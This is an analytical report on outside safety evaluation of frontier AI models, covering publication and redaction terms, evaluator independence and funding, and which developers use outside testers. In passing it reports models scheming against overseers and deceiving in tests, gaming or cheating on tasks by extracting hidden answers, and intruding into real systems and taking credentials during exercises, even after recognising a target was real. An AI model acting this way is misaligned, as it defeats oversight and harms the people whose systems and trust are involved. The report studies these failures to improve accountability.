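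The ban on redacting merely unfavourable findings gives limited protection, because an embarrassing fact about a company's training methods is usually also confidential, and OpenAI could cite confidentiality as its reason for the redaction. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably the stronger protection, because Apollo can use it without proving OpenAI's motive.

Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

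Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were missing, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that Apollo could not settle a question about monitoring, but they might not learn what the engineer had described.

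The attestation rule has a fair purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But OpenAI learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked, and if only a few people knew the fact, the company could guess who. Employees may worry about that after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may say so if these restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an oversight body separate from the company's management.

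Apollo Research calls the right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. The older Supplier terms treated the agreement itself as confidential. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company dictate different terms to each assessor. The differences make the reports harder to compare. For example, readers need to know that Transluce's contract forbade the subject of internal-only models to understand why its report doesn't mention them.

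### Unfavourable findings that did appear

Evaluators have published unwelcome findings even under the stricter terms. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes how Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published its own paper, with additional results, alongside the company's system card. Apollo found that o1 sometimes schemed against its overseers in test scenarios, and the press covered this widely. In April 2025, METR disclosed that it had limited time to test o3 and o4-mini and that o3 tended to game its tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

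The most severe published advice came from Apollo, which found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Anthropic should not release it, either internally or to the public. Anthropic printed the advice in its system card in May 2025, when it released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed the problem.

Two cases from 2026 concern much more capable models. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

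The cheating prevented METR from reliably measuring the model's time horizon, which METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR told readers that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

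| Model or system | Unfavourable finding | Where it appeared | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Apollo Research: scheming in test scenarios | Apollo's own paper and OpenAI's system card | With the release, December 2024 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR: limited testing time, and o3 gamed tests | METR's own account | Around the release, April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4, early version | Apollo Research: advice against releasing it | Anthropic's system card | With the release of a later version, May 2025 |
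| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI: two security flaws | OpenAI's own post | After release and repair, September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR: three significant issues in Anthropic's risk report | METR's review | Months after release, October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research: no formal assessment possible | Anthropic's system card | With the release, February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI: universal jailbreak | Public in the week of release | April 2026 |
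| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR: frequent cheating, no robust estimate | METR's own site | June 2026, apparently while OpenAI was limiting access |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | METR and Redwood Research: new vulnerabilities | A public summary | 72 days after the work ended, October 2026 |

Most of these findings became public at release or later, as we would expect from contracts that keep results on unreleased models secret. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Publication on launch day informs customers but comes too late for outsiders to object to the launch.

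None of the listed evaluators said publicly that a developer should not have released its product. Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4 came closest, but it applied to a version that Anthropic had since changed. Perhaps no evaluator reached such a conclusion, since METR and others judged the overall danger from current models to be low. An evaluator that did reach it would have had to rely heavily on confidential evidence, which developers have the most power to keep from being published.

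Developers also decide what goes into their own system cards. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant". It has voluntarily published some unwelcome results. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which OpenAI published jointly with Apollo Research, reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests across frontier models and introduced an early method for reducing it. Anthropic published Apollo's advice together with news of a fix, and OpenAI repaired the flaws CAISI found before publishing them. A finding that the developer could not fix would be a harder test of its openness.

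### What the record cannot show

Outsiders cannot tell from published findings how many others developers suppressed, because no public register lists the tests that developers commission. If evaluators publish 17 reports in a year, readers cannot tell whether developers commissioned 17 tests and suppressed nothing, or commissioned 25, in which case as many as eight unfavourable reports could be missing.

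Evaluators may also soften or drop a finding, though no clause requires it and the developer makes no threat, because they fear losing access to the next model. Even an evaluator that cares only about safety has to weigh this risk, because losing access would stop it from warning people about a more dangerous model later. Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 weeks after the institute disclosed embarrassing behaviour by Mythos 5. Whatever Anthropic's reason was, other evaluators could have read this as a warning.

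There is some evidence against the fear that testers who publish criticism will lose access. METR complained publicly about its limited time with o3, and OpenAI still gave it access to GPT-5 that summer. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR also evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before that model's release. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 and was later given access to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Developers have evidently tolerated this much criticism, but evaluators chose what to publish and may have published only what they expected developers to accept.

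Government testers depend less on developers for money, but they have other reasons not to publish. CAISI stopped publishing most of its findings in 2026 on instructions from administration officials.

### The developers' case for review

OpenAI gives two reasons for reviewing reports, confidentiality and factual accuracy. It argues that confidentiality agreements let it share material it would otherwise withhold. METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical details without evaluators passing them on, and considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. A ban on review might lead developers to share less, leaving evaluators with less to publish.

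Security is the best reason to delay publishing a finding. If CAISI had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI repaired the flaws, criminals could have used it to impersonate people on websites. Readers could also copy a published universal jailbreak, or learn from biological test results which questions get dangerous answers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published.

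Computer security researchers who find a flaw have long followed the custom of telling the company privately, often allowing it 90 days to fix the flaw, and then publishing whether or not it has done so. The delay protects users for a while, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. An AI developer with the right to approve what testers publish faces no such deadline. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols, which suggests that the company is moving towards the security custom.

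Accuracy is another reason for developers to want control over publication. A newspaper that reported only METR's 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly misled its readers, and a developer may know of a fault in a test that the evaluator missed. But a developer can correct errors by commenting before publication and replying publicly afterwards. It needs a veto only if the evaluator refuses to correct a serious mistake, and refusing would also damage the evaluator's reputation. Security and trade secrets justify removing particular details or delaying publication by a few weeks, but neither they nor accuracy justifies an unlimited right to block it.

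### Rules that would make silence informative

Some publication rules would let readers notice when a report never appears. The simplest is to announce each assessment when it begins, with its subject and an expected date. Apollo Research and Transluce both announced their pilots in advance. Transluce's six-week pilot began in December 2026, so if no report has appeared by the middle of 2027, readers can ask why.

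Evaluators would also need the right to announce that an assessment had ended early. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of METR's report on four developers, indicates that any company could have withdrawn from that assessment without a public note. If the summary is accurate, readers can't tell from METR's list of participants whether a fifth company joined and withdrew after seeing its results.

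If an evaluator normally prints a statement like METR's on redactions in every report, leaving it out warns readers that a company has removed something important, even when the evaluator may not explain the redaction. This works because a contract that forbids the explanation can hardly make an honest evaluator print a false assurance.

A fixed deadline would limit delays to publication. The European code of practice sets one, normally 30 business days, for independent evaluators who test a model after its release. A similar rule for pre-release tests could run from launch and cover the early checkpoints that are confidential under OpenAI's Supplier terms.

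Someone other than the developer's managers should also settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so it is a weaker check than a regulator, but it will see what the public does not. For models that OpenAI uses only internally, the committee will be the only body outside the company's management that receives Transluce's results, including unfavourable ones.

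## Who chooses and pays the testers

Freedom to publish matters less if the developer picked an evaluator that was unlikely to find much. A developer can influence the findings without altering any results, by choosing evaluators that are friendly, have a narrow subject or need its money.

A developer can gain from choosing its own testers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a serious flaw and each competent team independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A developer that hires one team gets a clean report 40% of the time. If it can hire up to three teams, stopping when one finds nothing, that rises to 78%. It will also be tempted to hire the team that found nothing for its next model, though that team may have been the least thorough.

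Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded their securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency went to another. The agencies wanted repeat business, so they had a reason to grade generously. AI developers have less need to shop around for a lenient tester, because they can usually release a model without outside approval.

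When a developer chooses an evaluator, it also chooses which question gets tested. In September 2026, METR evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide, METR wrote that its summary did not assess whether the model follows its intended goals. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been avoiding that question, since METR published a review of the company's own misalignment assessment a month later. But a customer who only saw that METR had tested the model could easily think the test covered both questions.

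### How developers choose now

Developers mostly invite evaluators they already know. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security firm that later became Irregular. Sixteen months later, OpenAI chose four organisations for embedded assessments, including METR and Apollo. Anthropic's first choice for embedded evaluation, Accenture, was already its business partner.

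Developers also choose testers for their expertise. For GPT-5, OpenAI used SecureBio's test of virology knowledge and METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, both developed by the evaluators themselves. Security vetting then rules out some candidates. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an embedded team. OpenAI has good reason to vet people who will see its unreleased models, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Requiring a security reason for each refusal would make that harder.

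Developers' choices of evaluator count against the suspicion that they want friendly ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept working with evaluators that had criticised them. Thezvi called OpenAI's November selection "Four Good Picks". But an evaluator known for candour is also more useful for publicity, so a developer that cared only about its image might have made the same choices.

### Evaluators that refuse payment

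METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include foundations, UK AISI and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though these commitments may cover several years. Its total contributions for 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC.

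METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate. It took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack or from Anthropic for evaluating Opus 5.5.

Refusing developers' money does not make METR fully independent of them. They give it many free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for using a model. Donors could perhaps pay for these instead, but they cannot buy METR access to an unreleased model. Donors may also have preferences. Those who fund research on the loss of control over AI might welcome alarming results, though METR has published reassuring ones. In 2025, for example, it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude was low.

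### Paid specialists

OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as payment or as credits for using its models, and that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline because of their "organizational philosophy". OpenAI argues that evaluators need stable funding. This is reasonable, because without fees only organisations with generous donors could afford to take part.

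An evaluator can lose money by reporting bad news even when no contract ties its fee to its findings. Suppose a firm earns $4 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing that client from 5% to 30%. The report would cost the firm $1 million a year on average. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor in this position has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

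OpenAI names SecureBio and Irregular among its testers but does not say which of its testers accept payment. Irregular is a venture-backed start-up whose business is security testing, so it probably accepts payment. SecureBio is a nonprofit, and public sources do not make clear how much of its model testing developers pay for. Developers could clarify this by stating in their system cards what each evaluator received.

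Goodfire is harder to classify. It sells tools for examining what happens inside a model and has raised money from venture capital funds. It lists Anthropic among the investors in its $50 million funding round of 2025. By February 2026 it was valued at $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire that summer for more than $5 billion. The Information first reported this, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 relays the details in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. OpenAI was investigating its security incidents at the time and wanted Goodfire's technology to understand how its models had behaved. Altman took part in the discussions. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers.

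If the report is right, OpenAI mainly wanted Goodfire's skill. It also accepted Goodfire as an assessor even though OpenAI's main rival had invested in the company ($1 million, according to IT之家). This supports the explanation that developers commission outside testing for expertise. But it does not make Goodfire an independent judge of OpenAI, because Goodfire plans to grow by selling to developers and OpenAI could renew an offer that Goodfire turned down. This would matter less if OpenAI called Goodfire a contractor rather than one of four independent assessors.

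Goodfire may not be the only case. OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*, which cites The Information. When a developer buys a firm like this, other developers and the public lose one of the few outside testers.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the firm's evaluation work at Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent. It also says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

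Accenture has a larger stake in Anthropic's success than its evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model (Anthropic, 2025). A report that Claude was unsafe would make those services harder to sell, so Accenture would have a conflict of interest even if it evaluated Claude for free.

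The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar evaluators from selling advice to the developers they assess.

Accenture can reply that it would withstand pressure better than a small nonprofit. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so losing its evaluation fees would barely affect it. It can also supply far more people than METR. But other large firms have similar conflicts, since Deloitte and PwC also belong to Anthropic's network of partners for selling Claude to businesses. Corporate customers know Accenture better than METR, which suggests that reputation with buyers played some part in the choice.

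### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. On independence, the signatories want developers to use evaluators that:

- no frontier developer owns or governs
- have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers
- accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings
- keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest

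They also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unflattering report. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The other conditions concern publication and access.

Apollo Research bars staff who have a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo also considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent evaluation. Its OpenAI pilot falls short of that. Apollo's rule on financial interests would exclude a Faculty engineer who owned Anthropic shares, but it would not address Accenture's business with Anthropic, which the forum's conditions cover.

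| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer owns or governs the evaluator | Met | Met | OpenAI did not buy it; Anthropic has invested in it |
| No other significant business with developers | Met, apart from free tokens | Not met | Doubtful, since it sells its technology to developers |
| No payment tied to findings | Met, since it takes no payment | Terms not public | OpenAI says it never ties payment to results |
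| Funding that survives bad news | Met, through donations | No public guarantee | Partly met, through investors |

Some signatories stand to benefit from these conditions. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed, and a ban on other business would exclude Accenture, which competes with them for work inside developers. The ban is still sensible, as its parallel in financial auditing shows. OpenAI's promise not to tie payment to results meets only one of the conditions, and probably the easiest, since a developer that chooses its evaluators can influence them anyway.

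### When the tester makes the mistake

An independent evaluator can still be careless. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found six in which it had broken into real systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that three organisations were affected. The evaluator, Irregular, had left live internet access on because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, while the models had been told they were in a simulation.

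In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company behind the website, took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognising that the company was probably real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was not part of the exercise.

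Anthropic had been in touch with two of the three organisations by early August, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic shares the blame, because it had commissioned tests of models without their usual monitoring and had not looked for such cases until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI's models also reached the internet during Irregular's exercises.

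These failures have little to do with who paid Irregular. A firm can know how to attack computer systems and still fail to seal off a practice network. Other kinds of evaluators have had security problems too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they saw nothing sensitive. UK AISI had an incident with Mythos 5 in July.

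### Few organisations to choose from

Developers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that few others are qualified. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them now work inside Anthropic. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the field is "not robust enough right now". A developer that rejected every evaluator with a business tie, a security lapse or too few staff might have no one left to hire.

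The scarcity of evaluators explains why the same ones keep appearing, but not why the developer has to pick the individual team members or pay a business partner directly. Scarcity also gives the best evaluators some power, because a developer that dropped METR would struggle to find a replacement that the public trusts as much. The field is growing, though. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

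### Taking the choice away from developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose a mandatory fund. Developers would pay fees based on how much evaluation they need, and an administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would pay the evaluators. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests and incident investigations, which developers could not block. Kalkar and her co-authors work for evaluation organisations, which could receive money from the fund, but the idea has wider support. Anthropic says that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

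Existing schemes suggest that the fees would have to be compulsory. American public companies must pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms, through a trust with an initial $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the Oversight Board depends on Meta for further funding.

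A pooled fund removes the evaluator's dependence on one developer's fees. If the developer still chooses the evaluator, though, it can still shop around, since an evaluator that wants more work has to please the company that picks it. To prevent this, someone else would have to assign the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint a "skilled person" to review a bank or other financial firm at the firm's expense. In the earlier example, a developer with one assigned team would get a clean report 40% of the time and couldn't raise that to 78% by shopping around.

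Assignment has risks too, because an official may send a team that lacks the right skills or choose one for political reasons. Political selection is a worry after the White House's dealings with CAISI in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues note that the supervising body does not have to be part of government. Developers would also need a right to object to a specific conflict of interest, such as a team member who owns shares in a rival.

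Accreditation deals with competence. An outside body would check evaluators' skills, methods and security before they start, then inspect a sample of their work and suspend those with serious failings. Its inspectors might have prevented the break-ins by checking whether Irregular's test networks were isolated. But accreditation alone would not stop developers from shopping among evaluators. Before 2008, the credit rating agencies had official government designation, and banks still used the competition between them to get better ratings.

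Nobody has yet settled the criteria for accrediting AI evaluators, but lawmakers have begun to set up approval systems. Besides California's process for designating evaluators, a Connecticut law of May 2026 lets the state pick up to five organisations for a pilot. Lehane of OpenAI says he told a sponsor of the FRONTIER AI Act that the company supports the bill's plan to license evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, argues that without government oversight, evaluators may start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business.

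Developers could do some of this without a law. The companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards, and at one of those meetings they could agree to pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the evaluators. Giving up the choice of evaluator would benefit a developer that wants the public to believe its test results, but not one that values control over them.

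## Developers that test little or decline, and what changed their practice

Some developers appear to use no outside evaluators. If all developers of powerful models face similar dangers, something other than the danger must explain why only some let outsiders test for it. Several companies also changed their practice between 2024 and 2026, and the events just before each change are evidence of why they changed.

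### When almost everyone held back

In early 2024 most developers gave outsiders little access. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude in pilots in 2023, but it seems to have had no special access to unreleased models for about a year afterward. Anthropic said working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff.

Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let UK AISI test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

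Sources differ on which companies had promised to take part. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to pre-release access. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* includes Meta among the companies that agreed to voluntary testing. Meta could therefore decline to take part without clearly breaking a commitment.

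Anthropic gave UK AISI a new model before release that June, two months after Politico's report, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute. By November UK AISI had tested 16 models in a year, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), though that count probably includes models already on the market. Companies could evidently solve the difficulty Clark described once they made it a priority. Embarrassment, work already under way and the American government's interest could each have contributed to the change.

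### Nine developers in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the broadest comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table shows what the institute found about each company's leading model.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | What the public could see |
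|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and others | Excerpts in the system card and some evaluators' own reports |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Anthropic's summary |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Google's high-level summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Meta's report, with a summary of Apollo's findings |
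| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified | Nothing about outside testing |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | Nothing about outside testing |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | Nothing about outside testing |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No public mention | Nothing about outside testing |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, by its own account | No results to publish |

A missing name does not prove that a company did no testing. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so their entries are based only on public documents. Evaluators can also decline. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short-staffed and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

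The number of testers is a poor guide to the depth of a test. Anthropic named only UK AISI, but it let the testers read the model's full chain of thought when they looked for signs of misalignment. One reviewer still criticised the company for its "minimal external footprint". The institute also looked for independent experts who had checked the nine companies' own dangerous-capability tests on these models, and found none.

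Overall grades are an even weaker guide to testing, because they also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military use. xAI's score fell from 1.23 in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.65 a year later, on a scale where an A is 4.0. Reviewers marked xAI down partly because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. That was a serious failure, but it has little to do with whether outsiders tested the model before release.

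### Google: outside testers, but late disclosure

Google used outside testers before critics accused it of secrecy. Its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro describes paid outside groups that had access to a version of the model for several weeks and could turn off its safety filters. Google did not name them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A Google product manager told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". Google published a short card about three weeks later, but the public could use the model in the meantime.

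In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google confirmed to *Time* that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after releasing it in March. It maintained that it was keeping its promises and that outsiders, including UK AISI, had tested the model.

Google gave UK AISI its next flagship, Gemini 3, before release that November, according to a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister refused to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and so withheld information that would have let the public compare companies.

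The letter may have influenced Google, but the European duty to use outside evaluators had also begun in August, and Google had signed the code. These two possible causes are hard to separate because both came within months of the change.

Google's terms are still restrictive. In its survey answers, the company said at least one evaluator had access to Gemini 3.1 Pro for more than two weeks, with safety filters off. It pays its testers and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not report any arrangement that lets evaluators publish their own accounts, and it has the final say over what its model card includes. Google also acknowledged making very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests without mentioning them in the card.

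### xAI: documents after criticism

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety test results. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had signed the Seoul commitments, which include transparency about risk assessments. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions. It published a model card in August.

Criticism seems to have led xAI to publish a document, but not to commission much outside testing. Its card for Grok 4.1, from November, reports the company's own benchmark results. The later *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that unnamed "third-party evaluators" received an early snapshot to test the model's refusal policy. Such a test can show whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it does not measure how much harm the model could do if someone got past the refusals.

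In May 2026 xAI joined Google and Microsoft in agreeing to tests by CAISI. The Next Web interpreted the agreements partly as a way for companies to show cooperation before the government made it compulsory. That July, xAI, by then doing business as SpaceXAI, wrote in its Grok 4.5 card that the card's primary purpose was to describe the model's capabilities so that users would know where it was most useful. This description of its main public document suggests that xAI was not competing for a reputation for safety.

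xAI has also been dismissive of outside ratings. When a reporter asked about the institute's index in late 2025, the company sent what seemed to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies", according to LexisNexis. The institute had received early support from Musk himself.

### Meta: from refusal to eight testers

In 2025, Meta seemed to be the developer most opposed to outside rules. It refused to sign the European code that July, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Less than a year later, Meta listed eight outside organisations in connection with Muse Spark and gave at least one of them a helpful-only version. It also told the institute that outsiders had finished their tests before the model was widely used inside the company. OpenAI reported that wide internal use of GPT-5.5 began before outsiders had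 finished testing it.

This is the largest improvement in the group, with some reservations. The list includes companies that advised on biosecurity or helped design tests, as well as companies that tested the model. Scale AI, which tested whether Muse Spark resisted harmful requests, is far from independent. Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The institute found no information about the testers' financial independence or their freedom to publish.

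The institute's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after its leadership changed. Wang came from a company that sells evaluation services, so he would have known what outside testers could offer. His arrival is one possible cause of the shift. Another is California's SB 53, which imposes a disclosure duty and came into force in January 2026, before Muse Spark appeared in April.

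### Who signed the European code

Signing the European code has been a poor predictor of which companies name outside testers. Meta refused to sign it and then named eight testers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the duty to use outside evaluators, but its next model card named none. Mistral signed the whole code, but its documents on Mistral Large 3 do not mention outside testing.

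xAI and Mistral may not have broken the code, because it allows exceptions and private reports to the AI Office. Meta refused the code but was still subject to the AI Act, so it had to show by other means, such as outside testing, that it had assessed its models properly.

Mistral also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the institute found that it still had none in 2026. Reviewers called Mistral the company most dismissive of frontier risk. The closest it has come to giving a reason is its leaders' doubts about the danger. If those doubts are sincere, Mistral would expect testers to find nothing serious and would have little reason to hire them for their expertise.

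### Chinese developers

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is the only Chinese company in the index that answered the survey, and it said it had commissioned no independent outside tests. It has a safety centre with more than ten technical staff and a policy of notifying regulators if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, but it has not published a safety framework. It gave no reason for not using outside testers.

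Chinese law may help explain this. Since 2023, companies have had to file a security assessment with the authorities before offering chatbots to the public in China. These assessments focus heavily on content that Chinese law forbids, so they are a poor substitute for tests of biological or hacking ability. But a company that already needs official clearance can't avoid regulation by volunteering for tests, and doing so earns little goodwill from a government that can demand what it wants. The institute's reviewers objected that leaving safety entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

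Politics also limits the choice of testers. American evaluators and government institutes have reasons to hesitate before helping a Chinese developer improve an unreleased model, and the developer has reasons not to give them access. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not explain their practice to the institute, so we can't tell whether they looked for outside testers.

### Models that anyone can download

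DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of leading models, as Meta and Alibaba have done with many of theirs. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and train away its safeguards.

Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for others. If someone finds after launch that an open model can help make a dangerous virus, the developer can publish a safer version, but a malicious user has no reason to update.

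Publishing a model's weights also makes it easier to test after release. Outsiders can examine the model's internals and retrain it without a contract, a deadline or the developer's approval, which is more freedom than evaluators get at any closed developer. In September 2025 CAISI published a report on its tests of three DeepSeek models, which DeepSeek had no power to redact. With a common jailbreak, one of the models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it.

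A developer of open models might argue that the public will test its model anyway. Public testing does let outsiders check the developer's claims, but it doesn't help prevent harm, since attackers get the model at the same time as the testers. A stronger argument is that open models usually trail the best closed ones, so releasing them adds less danger. How much less depends on the closed models' safeguards, because a weaker model without safeguards can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help.

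Secrecy is a weak excuse for these companies, because a company about to publish its model's weights has little to hide beyond its training methods and launch date. Outside testing should therefore be less of a burden for open developers than for closed ones, and more valuable to the public. DeepSeek and Mistral nonetheless report nothing like OpenAI's review of gpt-oss, which suggests that they have less reason to want testing.

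### What moved the reluctant

Google and xAI made changes after public criticism. Both started by publishing a missing document, which is easier than giving outsiders more time or access. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. xAI may care less about ratings. Reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, so probably few of its employees would be ashamed of a bad rating.

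Some evidence suggests that law was a cause. Meta and xAI both disclosed more about outside testers in their first major documents after SB 53 took effect. But SB 53 requires disclosure, not testing, so some of the change may be in what the companies publish rather than in how much outside testing they commission. xAI's brief reference to unnamed evaluators looks like the minimum disclosure, while Meta went well beyond what the law required.

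The most likely reason xAI agreed to CAISI's tests is that the government asked it to, since the agreements followed the administration's alarm over Claude Mythos Preview. Government influence can also reduce testing, as when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

There is less evidence that companies followed a rival's example. OpenAI and Anthropic had named evaluators for years before Meta gave such a detailed list, and xAI did not follow their example. Companies have more readily copied rivals in weakening safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. All four still invited outside testers. Testing is easier to keep up than a promise to pause, because a developer can release a model despite a bad result.

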